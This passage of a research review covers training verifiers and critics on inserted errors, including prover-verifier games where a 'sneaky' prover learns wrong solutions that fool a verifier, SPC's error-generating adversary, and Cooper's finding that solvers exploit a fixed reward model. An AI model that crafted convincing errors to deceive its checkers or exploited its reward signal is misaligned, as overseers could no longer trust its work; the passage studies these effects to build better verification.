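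Inserted errors avoid this shortcut because every problem that supplies a negative sample also supplies the correct original. But they allow the shortcut described earlier, which is to recognise the editor's style. A verifier that learned to do this would do well on test samples by the same editor but fail on errors from other sources.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) checked for this kind of clue in computer code. They paid programmers to insert bugs, then trained separate models to tell edited code from unedited code. Small models struggled, so the edits left no obvious marks. Larger models did steadily better, but the test cannot show whether they were finding the bugs themselves or fainter traces of the editing.

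A critic can also pick up the style of the critiques it learns from. Yang and colleagues first trained ProofVerifier to imitate critiques by the models that had labelled its data. Its reasoning got worse, probably because it copied those models' quirks, so the team dropped that stage and used only reinforcement learning.

### CriticGPT: bugs inserted by people

The bugs in that test came from the training data for CriticGPT, a critic OpenAI built in 2024 to help people review code written by ChatGPT. Programmers inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. To keep the bugs hard to find, they also ran an existing critic on the altered code and aimed for bugs it missed at least once in three tries.

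For CriticGPT, the programmer who had inserted the bug compared and rated several critiques of the altered code, and a reward model learned to predict these ratings. Reinforcement learning then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly, using those scores rather than a verdict as the reward.

Critiques were easier to rate when reviewers knew where the bug was. Reviewers often disagreed about which critique was better when the code was ordinary ChatGPT output with no known bug. Critics trained only on such code did much worse at finding both inserted and natural bugs, according to an automatic evaluation by GPT-4. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the reviewers' disagreement produced a poor reward model.

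CriticGPT found many more inserted bugs than experienced programmers, even though the programmers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On code with natural bugs that reviewers had already caught, raters preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. McAleese and colleagues estimate that a model without this training would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to find inserted bugs at the same rate.

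A critic can raise its chance of naming the known bug by listing more problems, much as a verifier can catch every error by rejecting every solution. The raters therefore also marked invented problems and trivial complaints in the critiques. CriticGPT produced fewer of these than ChatGPT but many more than people did. Programmers who used its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than programmers working alone, and they invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did alone.

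Paying people to insert bugs is slow, and their bugs differ from the ones models produce. McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to insert the bugs instead.

### Prover-verifier games

In another OpenAI project from 2024, Kirchner and colleagues had already trained a model to write wrong solutions that a verifier would accept. They wanted solutions that are easy to check, so they set up a game in which one large model, the prover, solves grade-school problems in two roles. Its task is to convince a much smaller verifier with a correct solution in the helpful role and an incorrect one in the sneaky role.

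Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier trains with the pairwise loss on correct and incorrect solutions, in equal numbers, from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains against this verifier. A solution with a below-average score earns −1. Above the average, a solution earns its score if it suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and loses that amount if it does not.

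Both models then go back to their starting point, and only the verifier's training data carries over. The only label needed is whether the final answer is right. Kirchner and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of the game, the stable outcome is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects every incorrect one.

In practice, the verifiers became harder to fool. The sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find incorrect solutions that scored as highly as correct ones. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound with a single flaw. The method worked only with a verifier of suitable size, since one as large as the prover did not become more robust, and training was unstable with a very small one.

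A verifier can also do well in the game by learning to tell helpful and sneaky solutions apart by style, since most helpful solutions are correct and most sneaky ones are not. In the first round, a very small model could soon separate the two styles almost perfectly, but by the last round it did little better than chance. Under a different reward, which prioritized giving the assigned kind of answer, correct or incorrect, over convincing the verifier, the styles stayed easy to separate and the verifier did not steadily become more robust.

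People given 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately when they came from later rounds. The sneaky prover's solutions became harder for people to judge, but that finding comes from a pilot study in which reviewers saw the rounds in order, so practice or tiredness may have affected it.

The main drawback was that the helpful prover solved fewer problems, about 60% compared with 80% for a model trained only to get the right answer. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained separate models to solve problems and to rewrite the solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for their version of the older game. Part of the gap between the two methods may exist because the prover in that version could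 not reason before writing its solution. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

### Cooper: updating a reward model during training

The verifier in the prover-verifier game gets new data only between rounds. When a reward model stays fixed throughout a solver's training, the solver has time to find and exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage this causes and tried to prevent it by updating the reward model at every step.

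Their reward model, VerifyRM, reads a problem, its reference answer and a proposed solution. They trained it with cross-entropy on about 58,700 solutions, keeping only those on which a rule-based program and a language model agreed about the label. During reinforcement learning, each step works as follows:

1. The solver writes 16 solutions to a problem, VerifyRM scores them, and the scores train the solver.
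2. A rule-based program, Math-Verify, picks out the solutions with a right answer, and one of these becomes the positive sample.
3. A language model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and Math-Verify checks the result. This becomes the negative sample.
4. VerifyRM trains on the pair with the pairwise loss.

The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems for two small models.

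| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify only | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed VerifyRM | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With the fixed reward model, both solvers ended up much worse than before training. The Qwen solver's reward rose almost to the maximum while its accuracy on one problem set collapsed. The damage was probably greater than the 38.9% suggests, since the five scores Hong and colleagues list for this run average only 29.2%.

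Cooper prevented the collapse but beat the rule-based program by only about half a percentage point. The updates hardly changed VerifyRM's accuracy on a standard test, which stayed near 89.7%. The fixed version had scored 89.4% on that test and still failed as a reward, so accuracy on ordinary solutions is a poor measure of how easily a solver can exploit a reward model.

Cooper depends on Math-Verify being reliable when it accepts an answer. On a test set, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct. Its rejections are less reliable, since 204 of the 738 solutions it rejected were correct. Cooper uses a rejection to confirm each negative sample, so a correct solution could be labeled as negative, but this risk is smaller here because the rewriting model is prompted to reach a wrong answer. The check covers only the final answer, so VerifyRM does not learn to judge whether the reasoning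 is sound.

### SPC: a game over single steps

Chen and colleagues' Self-Play Critic (SPC) combines inserted errors with an adversarial game between two models. The "sneaky generator" turns a correct step of a solution into a wrong one. The critic reads the problem, the earlier steps and the latest step, then writes a short critique with a verdict on the latest step.

The generator and the critic both start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and are first trained using PRM800K, the human-labelled collection of solution steps. The generator is trained on about 13,000 examples of turning a correct step into an incorrect one. It chooses one of five types of error, such as a miscalculation or a misread condition, before it writes the new step. The critic is trained on about 21,800 critiques whose verdicts match the human labels. SPC therefore relies on many existing human labels, though it needs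 no new ones during the game.

#### Playing the game

Each round begins with solutions that reach the right answer, written by three other models. The generator alters one randomly chosen step in each solution. The model that wrote the solution then serves as the solver in the test described earlier, continuing from both the original step and the altered one. Chen and colleagues keep the pair only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one.

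This strict rule makes it unlikely that a sound step counts as an error by chance, but it also discards real errors from which the solver sometimes recovers.

The critic then judges the altered step. If the critic catches the error, it receives +1 and the generator receives −1. If it misses the error, the rewards are reversed. The generator also receives −1 when its edit fails the solver test, because otherwise it could be rewarded for edits that don't make the step wrong. The generator is trained on equal numbers of edits that failed the solver test, edits that passed but the critic caught, and edits that passed and the critic missed.

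The critic also judges correct steps, so it cannot win by rejecting everything. For each altered step, it writes four critiques. When some are right and others wrong, they form pairs with the same input and opposite rewards. In the first round, the critic reached 76.8% accuracy when trained on these pairs, compared with 75.0% without them.

#### Results for the critic

Chen and colleagues tested the critic on 1,700 correct and 1,700 incorrect steps from *ProcessBench*. The critic judges one step at a time, which is easier than the benchmark's usual task of finding the first error in a full solution, so its scores are not comparable with standard *ProcessBench* scores.

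| Critic | *ProcessBench* accuracy | Correct steps accepted, PRM800K | Incorrect steps rejected, PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 70.8% | 67.8% | 74.2% |
| After round 1 | 76.8% | 59.4% | 86.1% |
| After round 2 | 77.7% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

Most of the gain on *ProcessBench* came in the first round, and the further 0.9 points could be due to chance. But the first round made the critic reject steps from PRM800K too often, and the second corrected this. For comparison, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model of the same size, scored 75.2% on the *ProcessBench* steps. The critic had learned from that model's critiques before the game began.

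The second round improved the critic only when the generator and critic were more evenly matched. Chen and colleagues first set the improved generator against the improved critic, and the generator won 13.2% of the games. Training on this data lowered the critic's accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%, possibly because it overfitted to errors it could already catch. They then set the improved generator against the original critic, and the generator won 32.5% of the games. Training on this data together with the first round's data produced the critic that reached 77.7% accuracy.

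The critic can also guide a solver by checking each step as the solver writes it. If a step seems wrong, the solver generates a new version, up to five times. On 500 problems from the MATH collection, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 47.0% to 54.5% and that of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 78.0% to 83.0%. For the distilled R1 model, accuracy rose from 87.7% to 92.3% on the MATH problems but fell slightly, from 53.8% to 52.6%, on the harder problems of AIME 2024.

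#### Results for the generator

The generator improved too. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the solver, the share of its edits that passed the solver test rose from 21.5% at the start to 33.6% at the end. The share of these valid errors that the original critic missed rose from 20.6% to 30.3%.

Feedback from the solver was essential. When Chen and colleagues excluded edits that had failed the solver test from the generator's training, it learned only from valid errors, whether or not the critic had caught them. Only 12.1% of its edits then passed the test, fewer than before the game. Even the fully trained generator failed about two times in three, although it was given a correct step and explicitly told to introduce an error.

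## Are convincing errors easy to make?

The low success rate of Chen and colleagues' generator is hard to square with the claim that errors are easy to make, unless one asks what kind of error it had to make. In the counting problem, "making an error" could mean any of these:

- Making any error at all takes one false line, such as "There are 7 multiples of 15."
- Making an error that a good checker misses takes more care. The argument that rounds 46.7 to 47 is an example, because its arithmetic and its answer are both right.
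- Making the error that a particular person would make requires knowing what that person misunderstands. A student who overlooks the double counting gets 33 + 20 = 53, so a trace that ends in 46 would not represent that student.

Strong models can reliably produce some error. *FLAWS* (2025) describes a test set in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted errors into scientific papers, each meant to undermine one of the paper's claims. At first the models sometimes made only superficial or stylistic changes. After the researchers rewrote the prompt to require a conceptual flaw that fits the surrounding text, they obtained more than 13,000 errors, covering all 623 papers. The other two tasks are harder.

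### The error a particular student would make

Education research has tested this task most directly, because teachers and tutoring programs need to practise on realistic mistakes. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, used 1,857 school mathematics questions with four answers each. Experts had written the wrong answers and described the misconceptions behind many of them. Ross and Andreas gave a model a question and a misconception, and asked which answer a student with that misconception would choose.

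| Model | Solved the question | Chose the student's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.4% | 66.3% |

Every model was much worse at reproducing the student's answer than at solving the question. But the second column gives credit for only one of the three wrong answers, so GPT-4.1's failures may include other wrong answers, which would still be usable as negative samples. The results show that a specified error is hard to reproduce, but they are little evidence of how hard it is to make any error at all.

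#### Checking that a misconception explains an answer

Ross and Andreas also developed a way to produce realistic mistakes without any examples from students. It relies on cycle consistency, meaning that a misconception inferred from a wrong answer should lead back to that answer:

1. A model writes three wrong answers to a question.
2. For each one, a model infers a misconception that would explain it.
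3. A model answers the question again as a student with that misconception.
4. If the new answer matches the original wrong one, the example gets extra weight in training. If the new answer is correct, the example is dropped.

One question asks for the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, which is 27. A student who thinks the range is the largest number would answer 17, so this misconception is specific enough to predict the wrong answer. The description "Does not subtract the smallest number from the largest" is too vague to pass because it fits 2, 12 and many other answers. Experts' descriptions can also be vague, so even a perfect simulator might score below 100% in the table above.

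Four rounds of this training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at reproducing students' answers from 40.8% to 44.4%. Its score for inferring the misconception from an answer rose from 0.178 to 0.204, on a scale where 1 means always ranking the right misconception first.

The check helped more as a filter. Of the wrong answers Llama wrote, 22.6% matched one of the experts' before filtering and 37.1% did after. For GPT-4.1, the share rose from 44.7% to 49.0%. About half of GPT-4.1's filtered answers still matched none of the experts', although some of these may be mistakes that students do make. *Exploring Automated Distractor Generation for Math Multiple-choice Questions via Large Language Models* (2024) had reported a similar pattern in older models, which wrote valid wrong answers that did not fully reflect students' common errors.

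#### Newer models

The strongest models of 2026 can reproduce a specified mistake when the problem is simple and the prompt explains the misconception. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin, 2026) tested 13 models on 60 questions about what a short Python program does. For example, Python skips the second half of an "and" condition if the first half is false, so a program can safely check that a list has an item before reading it. One misconception is that Python always evaluates both halves, and a student who believes this would expect the program to crash on an empty list.

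Claude Opus 5 solved all 60 questions. When asked to answer as the student, it chose the expected wrong answer in 96.7% of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 95.0%. Half of the questions were true-or-false, where a model that knows the right answer can give the other one. The other 30 were multiple-choice, and Opus 5 chose the expected wrong answer in at least 28 of them, because it failed to do so in only two of the 60 questions.

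Training on correct work seems to make it harder for a model to reproduce a student's error. Qwen3-coder, a 30-billion-parameter model specialised for programming, gave the student's answer in 45.0% of cases, compared with 86.7% for the general Qwen3 model of the same size. In most of the other cases, its written reasoning began with the misconception, then abandoned it and reached the correct answer.

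Strong general models do the same when they must sustain a mistake over several steps. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a student's flawed solution to a word problem with the last line or two removed, and told them to continue the reasoning without correcting it. The solutions came from MathDial, a collection of tutoring examples generated with GPT-3.5-turbo.

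| Model | Reached the student's answer | Reached the correct answer | Reached another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.6% | 70.4% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 34.4% | 25.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 49.9% | 17.9% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained for this task | 70.2% | 4.6% | 25.2% |

Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised Opus 4.6's score only to 25.7%. The small Llama model did best, but it had trained on 2,220 examples from the same collection, so it may have learned patterns specific to that data.

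Progress between the two models may partly explain why Opus 5 succeeded and Opus 4.6 failed, but the tasks also differed. Yeltekin's prompt stated the misconception and listed the possible answers. Ikram and colleagues' prompt did neither, so the model had to work out the mistake from a few lines and then carry it through to a new answer.

Models also tend towards the right answer when they write the whole flawed solution. Ikram and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a problem and a wrong answer, and asked it to write the reasoning of a seventh-grade student who makes one mistake. In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, receives 5 more, uses 3 and has 12 left. The model correctly found that the package held 10, then subtracted 6 without explanation to reach the required answer of 4. Ikram and colleagues call this "correct-then-fudge".

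A second model judged 67.3% of the 26,584 solutions fully typical of a seventh-grader. It gave the lowest score to 23.8%, mostly for fudging or incoherent arithmetic. But when the trained Llama model read each solution without its last line, it reached the intended wrong answer for only 42.9% of them. Some of that shortfall is due to the Llama model itself, which scored only 70.2% on the original student solutions.

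The filters also let through some solutions that fudge the answer. In one, the student correctly works out that a driver needs to average 90 miles per hour, then answers 60 because the driver has "already" driven at that speed.

#### Holding on to a misconception

A model can give a student's wrong answer without following the student's reasoning. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested this by having seven models play a student who had answered incorrectly, then giving them one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer, misaligned feedback addressed a different one, and generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong. If F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of cases in which the model then switched to the correct answer, the selective flip score is

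F_T − (F_M + F_G)/2.

A student who needs the right explanation before switching answers would have a high score. On arithmetic problems, Llama-3.3-70B switched after 91% of targeted comments, 89% of misaligned ones and 73% of generic ones, for a score of 0.10. For Qwen3-4B, the three percentages were almost equal. The test is somewhat harsh, because the prompt gave the model the wrong answer but not the misconception, and real students sometimes recheck their work when a teacher says it is wrong.

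Training raised the score by as much as 0.56, so models can learn to persist in a mistake. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on a misconception also applied it to problems where it didn't belong, which made them worse at solving those problems. Mixing in correct examples prevented this, even when they made up only 25% of the data.

#### Convincing but not typical

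People can mistake a model's error for a student's even when it isn't typical of the students the model is imitating. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 164 of 196 faulty programs written by models for students' work. They also rated the models' errors more plausible than real students' errors (4.27 versus 3.78).

Most of the models' programs had a single, well-defined bug. Faulty conditions made up 46.4% of the errors, and mistakes at the edge of a range made up another 21.9%. Students' errors were more varied, and 28.3% of their programs fitted none of the named categories. The models scored higher on plausibility partly because the scale favoured errors that looked like one identifiable misconception.

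### Errors that a checker misses

A verifier's training data does not have to imitate a particular student, but it does need some errors that are hard to detect. Di and colleagues trained a model to produce them by reversing the usual reward for solving problems. The reward for each solution depended on its format and its final answer:

- a wrong answer earned 1 + λ_r R + λ_c C,
- a correct answer earned λ_c C, and
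- a solution in the wrong format earned −1.

R is a reward model's score for the solution, and C is another model's rating of how relevant and coherent the reasoning is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. λ_r and λ_c are their weights. The generator therefore received the highest reward for a solution that looked correct but ended in a wrong answer. The format rule prevented it from getting the reward by leaving the answer out.

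The reward model gave the trained generator's solutions scores close to those of correct ones. In one example, it scored a wrong solution from the generator at +3.34, a correct solution at +3.21, and an ordinary wrong solution at −3.13.

This is weaker evidence of plausibility than it seems, because the generator had trained against the same reward model. It may have learned that model's particular weaknesses, so a different checker might easily reject the solutions. Still, the reward model was reasonably accurate. When Di and colleagues tested it on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to competition problems, it picked the correct one 81.4% of the time, compared with 72.7% for GPT-4.1.

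#### Whether the harder errors helped

Di and colleagues used these samples to train solvers, not verifiers. They paired each wrong solution with a correct one and trained the solver to make the correct one relatively more likely, a method called direct preference optimization. The solvers had already been through reinforcement learning.

Di and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by an average of 2.03% on seven tests over models trained with reinforcement learning. That number matches the difference between 39.89 and 37.86 in their results, but 37.86 is the average for a model also trained directly on wrong solutions. The model trained with reinforcement learning alone averaged 39.43, only 0.46 points lower. The averages also seem to divide the sum of seven scores by eight. Dividing by seven raises the improvement to only 0.52 points, and the model did worse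 on three of the seven tests.

When Di and colleagues used ordinary wrong solutions as the rejected examples, all three solvers they tested had lower average scores than after reinforcement learning alone. The average for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 32.14 to 28.28, whereas using more plausible errors raised it to 32.69. The more plausible errors at least avoided this damage, but the experiment did not test whether they would also make a better verifier.

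Another model classified the errors in both sets of wrong solutions. It labeled most errors in the ordinary solutions as faults in logic. The trained generator's errors were more often false facts, such as a misstated theorem or definition in an otherwise coherent argument. A reader can find a fault in logic by following the argument, but has to know the theorem or definition to notice that it is misstated.

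### Missing steps

Missing steps can be even harder to notice than false ones. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into explanations of moral judgements about images. The errors were omissions of a necessary premise or inference, contradictions within the explanation, and hallucinated details that were not in the image or text. Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether it contained an error. Six models did the same task.

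| Inserted error | Detected by people | Detected by models, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39.4% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 50–88% |

People also reported an error in 15.5% of explanations that had none, so they detected omissions only moderately more often than they raised false alarms. A model checked the same explanations five times. It found contradictions in every run but missed 58% of the omissions in all five.

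The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When asked a general question about errors, the checker detected 31% of omissions. With a prompt that described the types of error, it detected 79%, and the false alarm rate stayed at 20%. A third prompt, aimed specifically at omissions, raised detection to 90% but also raised false alarms to 50%. Describing the types of error made the checker better at telling sound explanations from incomplete ones, while the omissions prompt mostly made it more likely to flag any explanation.

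Moral explanations have no agreed list of necessary steps, and Park and colleagues suggest that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. That can't be the whole reason, because models also have trouble finding omissions when there is no doubt about what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify text removed from a document, and their performance was 56.9% lower on average than when they looked for inserted text.

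*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, attributes this to the fact that language models attend to the words in a text, and a gap has no words to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder recovers much of the lost performance, but a checker can't add a placeholder without already knowing where the gap is.

A more practical method is to list what a solution should contain and look for each item. An automatic search for better prompts in the same study found this method. For the counting solution, a checker could list the three numbers in the final sum and look for the earlier step that establishes each one, which would reveal that step 2 had been deleted.

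The method works only if the checker can write the list. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested whether models could complete lists of acceptable answers. When two answers were missing, the models found them only 10–15% of the time, yet they added about one unnecessary answer to each list that was already complete. In a long proof, listing every premise the argument needs may be nearly as hard as writing the proof.

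Omissions therefore complicate the idea that convincing errors are hard to make, because deleting a line takes no skill and the result often goes unnoticed. Deletions are hard to label correctly, though, because many are harmless. A developer who labels every deletion as an error would train a verifier to be too strict about gaps, as GPT-5.5 already was in Kong and colleagues' test.

### Does editing one step avoid the difficulty?

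An editor who changes one step of a correct solution should largely avoid the pull towards the right answer, as noted earlier.

Some evidence suggests that convincing errors are easy to make. In Ulusan and colleagues' test of Lean proofs, Claude Opus 4.5 could make minimal changes without special training, and it was worst at recognising the flawed proofs that these changes produced. Changes that broke only the Lean code may have contributed to that result.

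Chen and colleagues' results are less encouraging. By the end of training, only about 10% of their generator's edits both passed the solver test and went undetected by the original critic (0.336 × 0.303), up from about 4% before the game. At that rate, producing 10,000 convincing errors would take roughly 100,000 edits, and the solver would have to try to finish the problem several times for each one.

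The 10% yield probably makes editing look harder than it is, because the generator was a small model and the strict solver test may have rejected many real errors. The process also needs no human labour, which makes a 10% yield practical for many developers. Even so, it is far less reliable than making a crude error, which almost always succeeds.

The yield also falls as the critic improves, so a developer who wants hard negatives has to keep finding new ones.

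If a model has to rewrite the steps after an edit, it will again tend towards the right answer. The new steps should follow from the altered one, but a strong model may correct the mistake instead, as Opus 4.6 usually did with students' work. Chen and colleagues avoid this by ending the trace at the altered step, and Chi and Wang by having a symbolic prover recompute the rest. For ordinary mathematical prose, where no prover is available, a weaker model trained to continue mistakes may write the later steps better than a stronger one.

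None of this determines which mistake the editor should insert. A digit change may be easy to make, certain to be wrong and hard to spot, yet be a mistake the model under test would never make.

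## Do verifiers trained on inserted errors catch the errors models make on their own?

A verifier trained on inserted errors later has to judge the errors models make on their own. Inserted errors can differ from these natural ones in the content of the wrong step and in where it appears. Researchers call this kind of mismatch between training data and real cases a distribution shift.

In the counting problem, an editor who picks a step at random can write "There are 7 multiples of 15" for no reason. A solver can write the same line because it divides 100 by 15, gets 6.67, and rounds to the nearest whole number instead of rounding down. It may also justify the 7 in a plausible line just before. This solver still counts the multiples of 3 and 5 correctly, since 33.3 rounds to 33 and 100 ÷ 5 is exactly 20. Its method fails only when the fraction is above one half, whereas the editor's errors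 would be spread evenly across all three counts.

Let c be the context of an error (the problem and all earlier steps) and e the wrong step itself. The probability of meeting a particular error in a particular context is

P(c, e) = P(c) × P(e | c).

An editor can match the solver's mix of errors at a given point, P(e | c), and still get P(c) wrong by putting errors where the solver would not make them.

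### Small models correcting their own work

Wu, Kapur and colleagues encountered this problem in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (December 2025), when they tried to teach language models to correct themselves without reinforcement learning. Engineers had taught self-driving cars to do something similar by shifting the camera's position at random during training, so that the cars learned to steer back into their lane.

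The researchers trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families, on two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku grids. In 80% of the training traces, every step was correct. The other 20% contained one to four errors at random steps. In one example, a carrying mistake made 9,872 + 86,380 equal 106,252 instead of 96,252. The words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step followed each error. The models learned to predict the admission and the correction, but not the error.

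The researchers cut traces off just after the first error and had each model continue them. Some traces contained inserted errors, and others contained natural errors made by a copy of the same model that had trained only on correct traces. The researchers counted an error as recognised if the model acknowledged it in the next step.

| Model and task | Inserted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
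|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Models did not always correct the errors they detected. In multiplication, Qwen corrected 99% of inserted errors but only 40% of natural ones, and in a quarter of its failures on natural errors it repeated the wrong step. Training with inserted errors raised final accuracy in multiplication by less than 5 points over training on correct traces alone. In Sudoku, it added about 10 points for Qwen and Llama and none for Gemma.

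Wu and colleagues checked whether the inserted errors for multiplication were of the wrong kind. They took 100 traces with natural errors from each model, cut each trace off just before the error, and generated 10,000 inserted errors for that step. At least one matched the model's own error exactly in 95.3% of traces for Qwen, 96.0% for Llama and 99.0% for Gemma. They reported no such check for Sudoku, so inserting the wrong kind of error may explain part of the larger drop there.

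This check covers P(e | c) but not P(c), because it looks only at steps where the model had already gone wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a model finds 5% of steps hard and makes all of its own errors there. It detects 98% of errors on easy steps but only 8% on hard ones. If an editor inserts errors at random steps, 95% of them fall on easy steps, so the model detects 93.5% of inserted errors (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.08) but only 8% of its own. The gap would remain even if the editor's errors on hard steps were identical to the model's.

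Better placement may not be enough. Wu and colleagues tried more complex ways of choosing where to insert errors, but these did not improve correction. A natural error is often the model's best guess at that step, so the model may get the same wrong value when it recalculates. The repeated mistakes fit this explanation.

Recognition of natural errors also collapsed in Sudoku, where checking a move is much easier than finding one. The researchers added Sudoku because checking a multiplication step may be about as hard as doing it, which could have explained the collapse in multiplication.

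These results come from very small models correcting work by near-copies of themselves, which is probably the hardest case, so they don't show how well verifiers do in general. A separate verifier may not fail on the same steps. One that correctly rounds down would catch the incorrect count of 7 multiples of 15, whatever justification came before it. The scoring was also strict, giving no credit to a model that identified its mistake two steps later.

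### Where inserted errors have helped

Training on inserted errors raised the accuracy of SPC, Chen and colleagues' critic, by about 7 points on *ProcessBench*, where the errors are natural. But SPC had first learned from human-labelled natural errors, so the inserted errors only supplemented natural data. Training on inserted bugs also helped CriticGPT find natural ones. Chi and Wang's verifiers, trained on logic problems, transferred only weakly to mathematics, but both the subject and the source of the errors had changed.

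Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, tried one method on both kinds of error. Their veracity search labels every step of a trace true or false and looks for the set of labels that best fits the correct answer. For a problem x, a trace z and a correct answer y*, a set of labels v has the score

R(v) = P(v, y* | x, z),

which is the probability that a language model gives to the labels followed by the correct answer. A trace of N steps has 2^N possible sets of labels, so the search starts from a reasonable guess and flips one label at a time. It keeps every flip that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

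Kim and colleagues inserted errors by negating about half of the steps in correct traces. The natural errors came from traces that Qwen3-4B wrote. The table compares the share of steps labeled correctly with the share when a model is simply asked to label all the steps.

| Questions | Inserted errors, search | Inserted errors, asking | Natural errors, search | Natural errors, asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
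| Logic (ProntoQA) | 91% | 59% | 92% | 74% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 94% | 52% | 86% | 59% |

The search did well on both inserted and natural errors. On natural traces, it labelled every step correctly in 50% of the logic traces and 59% of the common-sense ones, which asking never did. But the search does not learn from inserted errors, so the result shows that a method can work on both kinds, not whether training on one prepares a verifier for the other. The search also needs the correct answer. GPT-4.1 supplied the labels for the natural traces, and Kim and colleagues call those results preliminary.

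They also trained a model on the search's labels so that it could judge steps without the answer. On logic traces with inserted errors, reversing the steps this model marked false raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 10 to 12 points. When they trained the model on labels for natural traces and used it on natural traces, accuracy rose only from 71.2% to 73.0%. The gains differed partly because the traces with inserted errors had far more to repair, with half of their steps negated.

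### Errors by stronger models are harder to catch

Natural errors also differ in how hard they are to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, 15 models each judged solutions written by all 15. The share of wrong solutions that the verifiers rejected fell substantially as the models that wrote them became more capable. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The share of correct solutions accepted rose slightly over the same range.

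The comparison used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, with one wrong solution per model for each problem, so the stronger models' errors did not simply come from harder problems. But this filter also lets in problems whose answer key is wrong, because every model will seem to have failed them. A strong model's "wrong" solution to such a problem may be right, and a verifier that accepted it would look worse than it was. Faulty keys are unlikely to explain a fall from 68% to 17%, but they could exaggerate it.

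Case studies in *Variation in Verification* suggest why verifiers have more trouble catching a strong model's errors than a weak model's. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a verifier can easily spot. When a strong model misses a case early on, its later steps tend to follow consistently from the mistake.

A trace with an inserted error therefore resembles a weak model's wrong solution if the editor leaves the later steps unchanged, but is closer to a strong model's if the editor recomputes them. A verifier trained only on the first kind of trace could do well on a weak model's output and badly on a strong model's.

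### Bug detectors and summary checkers

Researchers who build bug detectors met this problem years earlier, because labeled real bugs are scarce and they had made training data by inserting bugs into correct code. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) studied the problem for one common mistake, using the wrong variable. Their detector was almost perfect on inserted bugs. When they tested it on real bugs from GitHub instead, recall (the share of bugs it found) fell by 56%, while precision (the share of its warnings that were right) fell by only 7%.

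Adding correct code until its share was realistic then reduced precision to 3%. This second problem comes from how rare bugs are, not from what kind they are. In the main test set for this mistake, correct functions outnumbered buggy ones by 183 to 1. A detector trained on equal numbers of each found 35% of the bugs and raised a false alarm on about 5% of correct functions, so 97% of its warnings were wrong.

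Verifiers of reasoning face a milder version of this problem. Suppose 2% of a solver's steps are wrong, and a verifier rejects 80% of wrong steps and 10% of correct ones. Only 14% of the steps it rejects will be wrong. A verifier can therefore score well on a test with equal numbers of wrong and correct steps, yet be mistaken in most of its rejections when it is used.

Researchers had a similar experience with models that check whether a summary agrees with its source. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) describes making training data from sentences in source documents, paraphrasing them for positive samples and swapping names or numbers for negative ones. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) tested checkers trained on such data, using a test on which guessing would score 50%.

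- On held-out altered sentences, accuracy was above 90%.
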